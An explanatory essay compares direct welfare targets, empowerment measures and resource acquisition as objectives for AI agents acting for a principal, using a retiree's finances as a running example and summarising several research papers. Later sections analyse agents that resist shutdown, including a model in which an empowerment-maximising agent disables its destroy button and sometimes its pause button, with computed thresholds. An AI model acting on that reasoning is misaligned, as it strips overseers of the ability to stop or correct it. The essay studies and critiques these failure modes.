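# Resources, influence and empowerment as objectives for AI agents, compared with aiming at welfare directly

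## What an agent can be trained to pursue on someone's behalf

An AI agent is a program that pursues an objective by taking actions, such as sending messages, moving money or booking appointments, and adjusting each step to the outcome of the last. Many agents act on someone's behalf, and their developers have to decide what to train them to pursue. They can train an agent to pursue that person's welfare directly, or to pursue something that helps with almost any way of faring well, such as money, influence or the person's freedom to act. Philosophers and economists argued over a similar choice, about how to compare people's shares in a society, long before anyone could build such agents.

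Suppose Ruth, a retired schoolteacher, has an agent that pays her bills, invests her savings, answers her post and arranges her travel. Its developers could score a year of its work by her bank balance. They could instead count the options she has at the end of the year, such as the flats she could afford and the contracts she could still leave. Or they could try to score how well her life is going. In most weeks the three scores would rise or fall together. But if Ruth spends her savings on long visits to her daughter abroad, her balance falls and she loses some options, though her life may well be better for it.

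### Principals, welfare and proxies

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) calls the party on whose behalf an agent acts the *principal*, which may be a user, a designer or a company. The term comes from economics, where problems arise because the person hired has his own aims. With an artificial agent, they arise from the gap between what the principal wants and the objective somebody wrote down. Ruth is the principal in the example, but if her bank supplied the agent, the bank could also be the principal, and the two may want different things.

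*Welfare* here means how well the principal's life or situation goes. Philosophers mostly prefer the term "well-being", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains as whatever is good for a person in itself rather than for what it brings. Hedonists hold that well-being is the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it is the satisfaction of a person's preferences, and some count only the preferences she would have if fully informed. Objective-list theorists name goods such as knowledge and friendship, which on most versions of the theory benefit a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them.

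Each account of welfare faces an objection. Robert Nozick challenged hedonism by imagining a machine that supplies any experience one likes, and he thought it would be a mistake to plug in for life. Derek Parfit challenged desire theories by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but produces a strong craving every morning. An addict with an unlimited free supply satisfies a desire every day but seems to gain nothing. The usual objection to objective lists is that they are elitist.

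A developer who trains on welfare has to choose among these accounts, knowingly or not, and most choose preferences. *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) describes how current methods train models on people's rankings and comparisons of outputs, assuming that satisfying preferences serves the values behind them. It also collects the objections that people form preferences on false information and that people with few options adjust their preferences to match. If Ruth gave up hoping for long visits years ago because she thought she could not afford them, her stated preferences will not show the loss.

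A *direct welfare target* is a training objective meant to measure or estimate the principal's welfare, on whichever account of welfare the developer adopts. An *instrumental proxy* is a training objective built from things that are useful for many ends, such as resources, influence or options. Money is a means on all three accounts. Options are harder to classify, because an objective-list theorist can count autonomy as part of welfare, and an options score would then partly measure Ruth's welfare itself.

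The first definition uses the word "meant" because an agent can also end up pursuing a means when its developers never intended to train it on one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that watches a woman choose vegetables over ice cream. If she enjoys vegetables more, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Her choice is the same in both cases, so the assistant can mistake the second for the first and treat eating vegetables as part of her welfare when it is only a means to her health.

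### Who holds the means, and how they became a goal

An agent trained to increase a person's money, influence or options may leave them under that person's control or under its own. If an agent manages Ruth's savings, the money can sit in her own account or in one that only the agent can operate, and a score that counts funds under management would be the same either way. Similarly, the agent might win Ruth a seat on the residents' committee, or it might become the contact that her bank, landlord and relatives all write to first. When Ruth controls the money and influence herself, she can use them for purposes the agent never learned about, and she can dismiss the agent. She depends on the agent continuing to act as she would wish if it controls them instead. So an argument that people benefit from having more resources does not by itself support agents that accumulate resources in their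 name.

The other question is how a means such as money became one of the agent's goals. Ruth's developers may have trained the agent to increase her bank balance, or Ruth may have told it to build up her savings. The agent may also gather money without being trained or told to, because money helps with whatever else it is doing.

Marklund and colleagues use shutdown to distinguish a means that an agent pursues unasked from one that it is rewarded for. An agent with almost any objective has a reason to stay on, because it can achieve nothing once it is switched off. This is the long-standing worry about agents that resist shutdown. An agent may also stay on because of a mistake in its reward function. If a person wants the agent to shut down, steps towards shutdown are useful, and a reward function estimated from that person's choices may give a small reward for each one. An agent that collects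 these rewards does best by never finishing the shutdown. The two agents would look the same to an observer, but the remedies differ. Rewarding only the shutdown itself would fix the second problem, while the first can arise even when the reward function contains no such mistake.

### Reward and value

Both mechanisms depend on the distinction between reward and value. A *state* is how things stand at a given moment. A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action in each state, or the probability of each action. A *reward* function gives each state a number for how good it is to be in that state now. The *value* of a state is the reward expected from that state onwards.

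Marklund and colleagues base their analysis on a chain of three states, which closely matches Ruth's visits with her daughter. The reward is 0 in an ordinary month, −1 in a month when Ruth scrimps to save for the fare, which she dislikes, and 20 in a month with her daughter. The daughter's work seldom leaves room for a visit, so when the agent tries to arrange one in an ordinary month, there is only a one-in-fifteen chance that a scrimping month follows. From there, the agent can either book the trip for the next month or keep Ruth saving for another month. After the visit, the ordinary months resume.

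An agent that always moves on to the next stage takes Ruth round the whole circuit in seventeen months on average, of which fifteen are ordinary, one is spent scrimping and one is spent visiting. The circuit brings 20 − 1 = 19 points, or about 1.12 a month. No other policy does better; for example, never starting gives 0 a month and scrimping for ever gives −1.

Because the months run on without end, a plain sum of future rewards would grow without limit. Marklund and colleagues therefore count rewards relative to the best achievable average, which they write $r_*$ (here 1.12), and define the value of a state as the total of these relative rewards to expect from that state onwards under the best policy. It follows that the value of a state $s$ is its own relative reward plus the average value of the state that comes next:

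$$V(s) = r(s) - r_* + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s)\, V(s').$$

Here $r(s)$ is the reward in state $s$, and $p(s' \mid s)$ is the chance that the best policy leads from $s$ to $s'$ in one month. With Ruth's numbers, a month of scrimping has a reward one point lower than an ordinary month but a value about 16.8 points higher. The value is higher because starting with scrimping spares her an average wait of fifteen months, each worth 1.12 points. Scrimping therefore has the lowest reward of the three states but a value close behind that of the visit.

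That value exists only because the agent goes on to book the trip. If the agent keeps Ruth saving, the visit never happens and each month contributes only its −1, yet her bank balance rises in those same months. A developer who uses the balance as the reward therefore rewards the agent for savings that are valuable only if the trip follows.

### Dominated choices and partly observable welfare

One choice *dominates* another if it is at least as good in every case considered and better in at least one. If two savings accounts pay the same interest and only one charges for early withdrawal, the account without the charge dominates the other. A saver can see this without knowing how likely she is to want the money early. Proving that a choice is dominated is therefore a stronger objection than most, because the proof doesn't require probabilities or weighing one case against another.

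The "cases" may be future circumstances, different things the principal might turn out to want, or different people. They can also be compared by different measures. Scanlon (1986) makes this point in *Equality of Resources and Equality of Welfare* against the economist John Roemer, who had compared allocations by the utility each person gets from them. Scanlon notes that one could just as well compare the bundles of resources themselves, and reject an allocation when another gives someone a larger bundle and nobody a smaller one. The choice of measure can change which option ranks higher. Staying at home dominates visiting her daughter if Ruth's options are compared by money, because it leaves her richer however the markets move, but it may be worse for her welfare in every case.

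Welfare is *partly observable* when the designer or the agent sees only some of its components, or sees them late or with error. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a content recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and community well-being is extremely hard. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the objective. Ruth's agent can read the balance every morning. It can learn how she feels by asking, if she answers frankly, but it will find out only years later whether she regrets a decision. Instrumental proxies are appealing in large part because they are easy to measure, but what is easy to measure is not necessarily what matters most to her.

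### Primary goods and the conversion objection

The best-known philosophical case for judging people's situations by their means is in *A Theory of Justice* (Rawls 1999; first edition 1971). Rawls wanted to compare the prospects of citizens who disagree about what makes a life good, so he proposed comparing their shares of *primary goods*, "things which it is supposed a rational man wants whatever else he wants". In broad categories, these are rights, liberties and opportunities, and income and wealth, and he later adds a sense of one's own worth. Rawls considered the objection that one should compare the satisfaction people get from these goods instead, but he rejected it, partly for a practical reason. He thought reasonable people could agree on a public measure of things everyone normally needs, but he saw no prospect of similar agreement on how to estimate happiness. He also thought people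 could adjust their aims to their situation, so having expensive tastes gives someone no claim to a larger share.

*Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) criticises Rawls for assuming that everyone's physical needs and mental capacities fall within the normal range. People differ in what they can do with the same goods. Sen lists health, longevity, climate, location, working conditions, temperament and even body size, which affects how much food and clothing a person requires. A pension that gives Ruth a comfortable life with visits abroad may leave a neighbour who uses a wheelchair unable to travel. An index of primary goods would rank them equally. Sen called this a kind of fetishism because it treats goods as if they were the advantage, when advantage is a relation between goods and a person.

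Sen held this *conversion objection* to resources, but he also rejected *welfarism*, the view that only people's utilities determine how good a state of affairs is. In his example, a disabled man with a sunny disposition is no less happy than his neighbours. A rule that equalises happiness would therefore give him nothing, but Sen thought he still had a claim to help. Sen proposed looking at *basic capabilities*, such as being able to move about, to feed oneself adequately and to take part in the life of the community. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Capability Approach* defines capabilities in the later theory as people's real opportunities to do and be what they have reason to value. Capabilities in this sense fall between resources and welfare. Like a resource, a capability is something a person may or may not use, but measuring it requires knowing facts about that person.

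*Resourcists* compare people's means, while *welfarists* compare their welfare. Scanlon, who defends a resourcist view, grants that any list of resources must be justified by the needs and interests of the people it is for. He denies that this makes everyone a welfarist, because the justification can appeal to interests that people share, such as food, shelter, education or the chance to practise a religion, without adding them up into a total of satisfaction. If Ruth's faith makes her feel guilty, for example, a welfarist has to count the guilt as a loss that calls for compensation. Scanlon finds that odd, because Ruth holds her beliefs because she thinks they are true, and doesn't regard them as bad luck. He also argues that people don't think they have reason to change their preferences just because the change would bring more satisfaction. For an agent scored on Ruth's contentment, the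 easiest way to raise the score might be to persuade her to give up her faith.

Rawls's argument about citizens applies imperfectly to AI agents. He needed a measure that millions of people could publicly accept, whereas Ruth's agent has one principal and can ask her what she wants. This removes much of his practical reason for focusing on means, but that reason still holds for a company that trains a single model to serve millions of principals. Sen's objection applies fully in both cases.

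### Where the positions part

There are at least three views on what an agent should pursue for its principal, the person it acts for. Some writers would have the agent acquire resources and influence for her, because she can later use them for purposes that no developer foresaw. Others would train it to increase her own ability to act. Their main measure of this ability is empowerment, the largest amount of information that her actions can carry about later states. Those who favor aiming at welfare directly would have the agent estimate what is good for her, usually from her choices or ratings, and acquire resources or other means only as far as they promote what it estimates to be good for her.

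Much of the disagreement is about how each approach can fail. An agent rewarded for acquiring a means, such as money, may never put it to use, as in Ruth's endless months of saving. The theoretical question is when this happens and how small a mistake is enough to cause it. A rule that does not take account of what people want may also select an outcome when all of them would prefer another available one. But an estimate of welfare based on partial and late evidence may be wrong in ways that a bank balance is not, and it is not obvious in advance which error is worse. Money and influence that go to Ruth may also come from a *bystander*, a person whom the agent affects but does not serve. How often any of this happens depends on what developers train and what the agents then do, which cannot be determined by reasoning about Ruth's case.

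## Making the person more able to act

An assistant can aim to expand what its principal is able to bring about, without using any information about what she wants. Such an objective is *goal-agnostic*. An agent with this aim would keep Ruth's passport valid, press the landlord to fix the lift and warn her when fares are about to rise, without estimating how much she would enjoy seeing her daughter.

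### Why leave the person's goals out

The main argument is that people's wants are hard to learn. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, point out that people's goals change, that the same behaviour can fit different goals, and that any prediction of goals is uncertain. For example, the woman's choice of vegetables over ice cream fitted two quite different accounts of what she cared about. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, add that people may pursue their goals badly or not know what they are. An agent that infers goals has to assume something about how people's goals affect what they do. If that assumption is wrong, watching the person for longer may only make the agent more confident in its mistake.

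An agent can establish what a person can bring about more easily than what they want. With a *world model*, which predicts how things change after each action, it can work out that a valid passport makes more journeys possible than an expired one, whoever holds it. Heitzig and Potham's agent also needs a model of how people behave when they have a given goal. It can get both models from data about people in general, so it doesn't need a profile of Ruth's desires, which could contain errors that mislead it.

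A wrong guess about a person's goal can also be worse than no guess. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a person heading for one of four closed doors that a robot can open. She wants door C, but the robot infers B and opens only that one. A robot that tried to increase her control over where she ends up would open both B and C. Opening A, which is too small for her, or D, which leads to the same place as C, would not increase her control.

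Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021), in *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, start from instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring resources. AI safety researchers mostly discuss this tendency as a danger. Franzmeyer and colleagues reason that if most goals require the same things, providing those things is the best bet for a helper that knows nothing about the other agent's goal. They grant that this can fail in a particular case.

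Some defenders also value the person's own part in bringing about the result. Du and colleagues imagine someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the far end or clear a path. An objective that counts only her arrival rates both options equally, while one that counts her control favors clearing the path and letting her walk.

### Empowerment in bits

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew or not. Most people would say yes even if they have no bottle to open, because it is generally better to be prepared. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv turned this into a number in 2005. They treated the path from an agent's actions to what it later senses as a communication channel. *Empowerment* is the capacity of that channel, the most information it can carry:

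$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} \big[\, H(S') - H(S' \mid A) \,\big].$$

Here $A$ is the action, or sequence of actions, taken in state $s$, and $S'$ is the resulting state. $H$ is *entropy*, the uncertainty about an outcome measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. $H(S')$ is the uncertainty about the resulting state before the action is known, and $H(S' \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains afterward. The difference is the information the action gives about the resulting state. The maximum is over every probability distribution $p(a)$ over actions, because empowerment measures what the agent could do, regardless of what it does.

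Suppose Ruth is at a station with four trains leaving for four different towns. Her choice of train determines her destination, so $H(S' \mid A)$ is zero. $H(S')$ is largest, at $\log_2 4 = 2$ bits, when she is equally likely to pick any of the four. In general, $k$ certain and distinct outcomes give $\log_2 k$ bits. Doubling the number of towns adds one bit, and a second train to the same town adds nothing.

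Now suppose that faulty signals send each train to the wrong town one time in ten, with the other three towns equally likely. When Ruth boards a train, she has 0.63 bits of uncertainty about where she will arrive, so her empowerment falls to 1.37 bits. If the signals sent every train to a random town, she could still end up in any of the four, but her empowerment would be zero because her choice of train would not affect where she arrived.

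Early work used empowerment to guide an agent's own behaviour. In a maze where the result of every move is certain, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of squares it can reach in a fixed number of moves. Salge and colleagues equate zero empowerment with the agent's death, so an agent that maximises empowerment has a reason to avoid dying. They also note that such an agent will not seek a state somebody wants if that state has low empowerment. The month Ruth spends with her daughter, with her savings gone, could well be such a state.

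### From measuring agents to assisting people

As Du and colleagues recount, Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton designed companion characters for computer games in 2016. Each companion's objective combined its own empowerment, the player's empowerment, and its influence over the player. Salge and Polani, in a 2017 article proposing empowerment as a replacement for the three laws of robotics, replaced the robot's influence over the person with the person's influence over the robot. Both proposals discussed assistance mainly conceptually, and Du and colleagues believed their own work was the first to try the idea successfully with human users.

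Du and colleagues' method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE), adds the person's empowerment, multiplied by a weight the designer sets, to any other reward the assistant has. Exact empowerment takes too long to compute while a person is waiting, so they use a stand-in: the program simulates several runs of random actions from the current state and measures how widely the end states spread. This loses the distinction that the station example depends on, because end states can also spread by chance. They note that the stand-in assumes the same amount of noise everywhere.

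The AvE paper first compared its method with goal inference on a grid. A simulated person tried to walk to a goal, but blocks too heavy for her to move stood in the way. An assistant that could not see the goal moved the blocks for her. The table gives the results of 100 trials in which four blocks boxed her in at the centre of the grid.

| Assistant | Reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
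|---|---|---|
| Goal inference, two candidates including the true goal | 100% | 2.57 |
| Goal inference, two candidates, true goal missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Goal inference, every square a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Exact empowerment | 100% | 4.8 |
| Spread of end states | 100% | 6.71 |

Goal inference was best when the list of candidate goals was short and correct. Otherwise the assistant sometimes put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no further evidence, and both stayed stuck until the trial ended. Empowerment avoided this problem but made the person take nearly twice as many steps as goal inference with a short, correct list. When the person started in a corner, the same pattern was weaker, and goal inference succeeded in at least 90% of trials.

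The second test used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a craft between two flags. Twenty people each played 50 games with each of two copilots, programs that could change the player's inputs. They landed successfully in 17% of games with the ordinary copilot and 33% with the copilot that also received an empowerment bonus. The bonus led the copilot to slow and steady the craft, which made it easier to steer. Both copilots were rewarded for landing between the flags, although neither could observe the flags, so neither copilot was goal-agnostic. The study therefore supports adding empowerment to a task reward, but it doesn't show whether empowerment can replace one. When Du and colleagues set the weight on empowerment too high, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because a craft in the air can still go anywhere.

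AvE needs a simulator for trying out random actions, but Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn from observation alone. They proposed three measures of how much choice another agent, the leader, has. The first counts the states the leader can reach within a given number of steps. The second is the entropy of the leader's state after those steps. If each action has only one possible result, this equals empowerment calculated with the leader's ordinary behaviour in place of the maximum over $p(a)$. The two differ when results are random, and Ruth would score a full two bits of entropy on the randomly routed trains. The third measure is just the entropy of the leader's next action. In support, they cite Turner and colleagues, who use POWER to measure how well a state serves many possible goals and show that under certain conditions most goals favour keeping options open.

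Franzmeyer and colleagues first placed a leader in a small grid where it could reach an apple only if a helper stood on a switch that held a door open. Helpers that looked far enough ahead, and gave enough weight to the future, learned to stand on the switch. In a variant, the door was always open and the apple lay in a dead end. Far-sighted helpers kept out of the way, but some short-sighted ones blocked the entrance because the leader would have few choices inside a dead end. AvE held the door open at only one of the three planning horizons tested, and at that horizon it also blocked the dead end.

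Franzmeyer and colleagues then used the third measure, which takes less computation, in two harder games. In one, two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to collect it, and the helper was about as useful as one trained directly on the leader's reward. In the other, helpers protected a leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward did. They suggest this was because the third measure gave the helpers feedback at every step, while the leader's reward changed only when a pursuer caught it.

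These results are encouraging for a helper that knows nothing of the goal, but every leader was a trained program rather than a person. In the foraging and tag games, the helper's reward also came directly from the leader's policy, so these games did not test whether a helper could estimate that policy by watching the leader. The entropy of someone's next action is also a strange thing to maximise. It is high when several actions look equally good, but also when the person is undecided, and it is low when they know exactly what they want.

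### Effective empowerment

Myers and colleagues change what the assistant measures. Ordinary empowerment depends on the best possible way of using one's actions, which the assistant never observes. *Effective empowerment* is the same kind of quantity for the way the person actually acts:

$$\mathcal{E} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, I(a_t ; s^+ \mid s_t)\Big].$$

$I(a_t; s^+ \mid s_t)$ is the information that the person's action at time $t$ carries about $s^+$, a state at some randomly chosen later time. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how far ahead the calculation reaches. Because the formula sums over all later moments, the assistant has a reason to act now to give the person more control later. In plainer terms, *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) says that people have more effective empowerment when they have greater mastery of their environment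 or can reach a larger share of its states.

The assistant estimates this by *contrastive learning*, which trains a neural network to distinguish the state that followed a given moment from states drawn from elsewhere in the data. The network learns to score possible futures both with and without the person's current action as an input. The difference between the two scores shows how much her action changed the chances of a given future, and the assistant receives that difference as its reward. The assistant has to observe her actions, but it doesn't need a simulator or a guess about her goal.

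Myers and colleagues also prove a link to what the person wants. Let $\mathcal{J}$ be the reward she obtains with the assistant's help, averaged over all the goals she might have. Then

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, \mathcal{J},$$

where $e$ is about 2.718 and $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. Effective empowerment therefore sets a floor under her average reward. For a given $\beta$, four times as much empowerment doubles the floor.

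The proof has four assumptions. The person must be *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that her chance of taking an action grows exponentially with its value to her. Some combination of her behaviour and the assistant's must be able to reach every state. The discount factor must be close enough to 1. Finally, every way of dividing a fixed amount of her reward among the states must be equally likely.

The theorem depends most on the last assumption, a uniform spread of goals, which is also the least realistic. Under it, Ruth is as likely to care about standing in a particular car park as about sitting in her daughter's kitchen. If her goals could be anything, more control over everything unsurprisingly serves her well on average. The theorem does not guarantee a benefit to a person with one settled aim, nor does it show that the assistant with the highest effective empowerment produces the highest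 reward.

Myers and colleagues again used the grid with movable blocks. With two blocks, their method eventually did about as well as AvE but learned more slowly. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better, while AvE did worse than an assistant that moved at random. They also tested their method in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks prepare dishes together. The other cook was a program trained to imitate human players. Their assistant scored about 91 in the Cramped Room layout, against 69 for random moves, and 72 against 59 and 8.4 against 6.0 in the other two layouts. In one of those two, it waited for the other cook to put an onion in an empty pot and then added another to the same pot, although a different pot was nearly full.

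Myers and colleagues also tested an assistant that inferred the human's reward. It scored 39 in Cramped Room, far below random moves, and about the same as random moves in the other two layouts. Because this baseline did no better than chance, beating it doesn't show that empowerment is better than a good direct welfare target, though the result does show how badly reward inference can go wrong. The experiments involved no real people, which they list as a limitation. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) has since adapted the objective to language models that help people write code.

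### Counting goals that a person can attain

Heitzig and Potham accept the case for leaving actual goals out, but they object that channel capacity has no clear connection with attaining goals, which they take to be central to power. Their measure therefore considers a wide range of goals that a person might have. A goal $g$ is a set of states in which she would have what she wants. Her *goal-attainment capability* $C_g(s)$ is 1 if the current state is already in that set. Otherwise it is

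$$C_g(s) = \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}\big[C_g(s')\big],$$

the capability she can expect at the next step, reduced by a discount factor $\gamma_h$ below 1, and it is zero if the process ends without her reaching the goal. It is thus the probability that she attains the goal, marked down for delay. The expectation uses a model of how she would behave if $g$ were her goal, including her slips and mistaken beliefs. Her individual power adds up her capabilities for all the possible goals:

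$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

Heitzig and Potham derive this form from requirements on any sensible measure of power. The logarithm follows from requiring power in two unrelated situations to add up. The exponent $\zeta$ has to exceed 1 because they require power to rise when capability moves from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. They favour $\zeta = 2$. If Ruth can attain any one of $k$ goals immediately and with certainty, $I$ equals $\log_2 k$, the same as empowerment.

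The measures differ once chance is involved. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, compare a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. Suppose Ruth can take one of two trains, and a coin toss decides which of two towns each train goes to, with four different towns in all. Her choice of train still determines which pair of towns she might reach, so her empowerment is one bit, as it would be if each train went to a single certain town. But she can reach any particular town only half the time. With $\zeta = 2$, the sum is $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$ and her power is zero bits, compared with one bit for the two reliable trains. If Ruth needs to get to a particular town, the second measure describes her situation better.

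The population version of the measure, which combines the power of several people and favours those with the least, raises separate questions. The 2026 paper contains proofs about small invented situations. It does not test whether the measure can be estimated in large environments or how it affects real people.

### How many options to offer

A common complaint about empowerment is that an assistant maximising it would give its principal too many options. Channel capacity always rises when a person gains another distinct outcome that they can bring about with certainty, so an assistant that maximised it would send Ruth every flat on the market. Heitzig and Potham's measure, however, allows for the mistakes that people make when they choose from long lists.

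Suppose the assistant offers $k$ flats, and that Ruth might have her heart set on any one of them. She is Boltzmann-rational with reliability $\beta$, so the chance that she picks the flat she wants is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{\beta}}{e^{\beta} + k - 1}.$$

Each additional flat is another possible goal, but it also makes a mistake more likely. Her power is $\log_2 (k\, p_k^{\zeta})$. Its slope is zero when $e^{\beta} + k - 1 = \zeta k$, which gives the best size of menu:

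$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta} - 1}{\zeta - 1}.$$

With $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$, this is $(20.1 - 1)/1$, or about 19 flats. The table compares that menu with a shorter and a longer one.

| Flats offered | Chance that Ruth picks the one she wants | Individual power | Channel capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 bits | 2.32 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 bits | 4.25 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 bits | 6.64 bits |

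The measure does limit the size of the menu, but few people would choose that limit for themselves. On the menu of 19, Ruth picks the wrong flat almost half the time. With $\zeta = 2$, the best menu gives any reasonably careful chooser, not just one with $\beta = 3$, only a little more than an even chance of getting what she wants. A designer who finds that too low can raise $\zeta$. At $\zeta = 3$, the best menu has about ten flats, and Ruth picks correctly 69% of the time.

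The best number of flats also depends heavily on how careful the assistant assumes Ruth is. With $\zeta = 2$, it is about two if $\beta$ is 1 and about 147 if $\beta$ is 5. An assistant that overestimates how careful she is would still overwhelm her, and estimating $\beta$ from her behaviour brings back some of the difficulty of inferring what she wanted from what she chose.

### Options that nobody wants

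The menu calculation treats every flat as equally likely to be the one Ruth wants. If the assistant can find either three flats near her daughter or nineteen in towns she has never considered, it scores higher by finding the nineteen. This objection is more fundamental than the one about long menus, because limiting the number of options doesn't show which ones matter to her.

Heitzig and Potham hope to draw the set of possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general, which would leave out goals that hardly anyone has. They concede that the choice of set can distort the result. Some goals have many more variants than others, so a list that distinguishes twenty colours of front door would overstate how much power a person has by being able to repaint one. Their alternative is to treat every state as a possible goal, but the count then depends on how finely the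 world model divides up the world, which is also a choice someone has to make.

A more direct remedy is to give more weight to goals the person is more likely to have, and to revise the weights as the agent learns about her. Heitzig and Potham describe this as a middle ground between their approach and *assistance games*, in which the agent shares the person's reward function but must learn it from her behaviour. Weighting goals this way would answer the objection about unwanted flats, but the assistant would again depend on inferring what Ruth wants, which the goal-agnostic approach was meant to avoid.

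Myers and colleagues instead claim that effective empowerment helps people reach the states they desire rather than all states, because it is calculated from how people actually behave. If Ruth never looks at flats in distant towns, making them available adds little to the measure. But this makes present habits the standard. If she has given up hoping for long visits to her daughter, she will not try to arrange one, and the assistant will get little credit for making one possible.

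Some of the things that people want most reduce their options. Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child and so has fewer places to go on holiday, and say that an assistant should not obstruct such a choice. The helper that blocked the dead end similarly obstructed a leader whose goal was the apple inside.

Heitzig and Potham's measure does somewhat better here, because a person's power includes her capability to achieve goals such as having a child or spending her savings on a long visit. An assistant that always prevented her from achieving one of these goals would reduce her capability for it to zero. But the assistant also counts the power she will have afterwards, so it has some reason to delay any irreversible step.

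### Asking for confirmation and being switched off

Heitzig and Potham work out how long such a delay would last in a simple case. A person wants the agent to do either A or B and gives the wrong order with probability $\epsilon$ each time. The agent can commit to acting only after she has given the same order $k$ times in a row, and if her orders conflict, she starts again. More repetitions make the agent less likely to act on a mistaken order but take longer. With a 10% error rate and a discount factor of 0.99, her capability is 0.89 if the agent obeys at once, 0.96 if it asks for one confirmation and slightly below 0.96 if it asks for two, so the agent asks for one. An agent that maximised channel capacity would have no reason to ask, because channel capacity does not reflect human error.

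They also examine whether the agent would let a person switch it off. In their model, she has $y$ bits of power while the agent is helping and only $x$ bits without it. The agent can enable or disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. A working button gives her one more yes-or-no choice, worth one bit, so the agent has a reason to leave it working. The agent weighs this against the help she would lose by switching it off.

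For most values in the model, the agent leaves the pause button working and disables the button that destroys the agent. When the person has a lot of power either way, the agent leaves the pause button working roughly when $p \times (y - x) < 1$, where $p$ is the chance at each step that she pauses the agent and $y - x$ is the power in bits that she loses by pausing it, so her expected loss must be smaller than the one bit she gains from having a working button. If the help is worth ten bits, for example, $p$ must be below about one in eleven. The agent tolerates a much smaller risk of destruction, because destruction ends the help for good. With the same ten bits, a discount factor of 0.99 and a one-in-twenty chance of a pause, the paper's approximation has the agent leave the destroy button working only if the chance of her pressing it is below about one in a thousand at each step.

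Even these thresholds may be too high. The proof assumes that the agent's reward is a power of the person's bits, but the paper's equation for long-term power makes it exponential in them. With a reward of $-2^{-I}$ at each step, the agent in the same example disables the pause button once $p$ exceeds about one in a thousand. If its help is worth only one bit, it still leaves the button working at any $p$. With either reward, an agent becomes less willing to let anyone turn it off as its help becomes more valuable.

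Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their agent would sometimes refuse to be paused or destroyed. They are unsure whether this is undesirable, because the agent would refuse only when doing so increases human power by their measure. But the agent estimates this increase from its own world model, and a person may want to destroy it precisely because she thinks that model is wrong. For such failures, they suggest making the agent assume some chance that it will become corrupted and start to reduce human power. This would give it a reason to keep people from depending on it too much, and perhaps a reason to leave the destroy button working, though they do not calculate whether this would be enough.

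## Acquiring resources and influence for the principal

An agent can also acquire money, property, contacts and influence over other people's decisions for its principal, and leave her to decide later how to use them. Ruth's agent would invest her savings, help her win a seat on the residents' committee and look for bargains, without deciding whether she should spend the proceeds on visits, a new flat or a donation to her old school. The agents in the last section worked to widen what a person could bring about in her current situation, whereas this one accumulates resources and influence because it expects Ruth to be glad of them whatever she turns out to want.

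### Measuring power across many goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from a philosophical account of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Money is power in this sense because it helps with many goals, and a person who is tied up has little power. The paper measures the power a state gives an agent by how well the agent could do from that state, on average across randomly drawn goals, if it pursued each goal perfectly.

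A goal here is a reward function $R$. The *optimal value* $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the total reward from state $s$ onwards under the best policy for that goal, with discount factor $\gamma$. Their measure is

$$\mathrm{POWER}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_R\big[\,V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\,\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ removes the reward for the current state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the remaining total into an average per step, so that it stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

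Suppose Ruth has sold her house, and her agent can either buy a flat by the sea today or leave the money in a deposit account for a year. By then someone else will have bought the seaside flat, but two others will be for sale, one near her daughter and one in the town centre. Ruth will stay for good in whichever flat she gets. Each possible goal assigns each of the four states, the account and the three flats, its own reward between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely.

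Nothing further can change once she owns the seaside flat, so its POWER is the average of a single random reward, which is 1/2. From the account, the best policy moves her to the better of the two remaining flats. The larger of two random rewards averages 2/3, so the account's POWER is 2/3. With $k$ flats for sale, it would be $k/(k+1)$. The hundredth flat adds only about 0.0001, whereas empowerment, at $\log_2 k$ bits, grows without limit.

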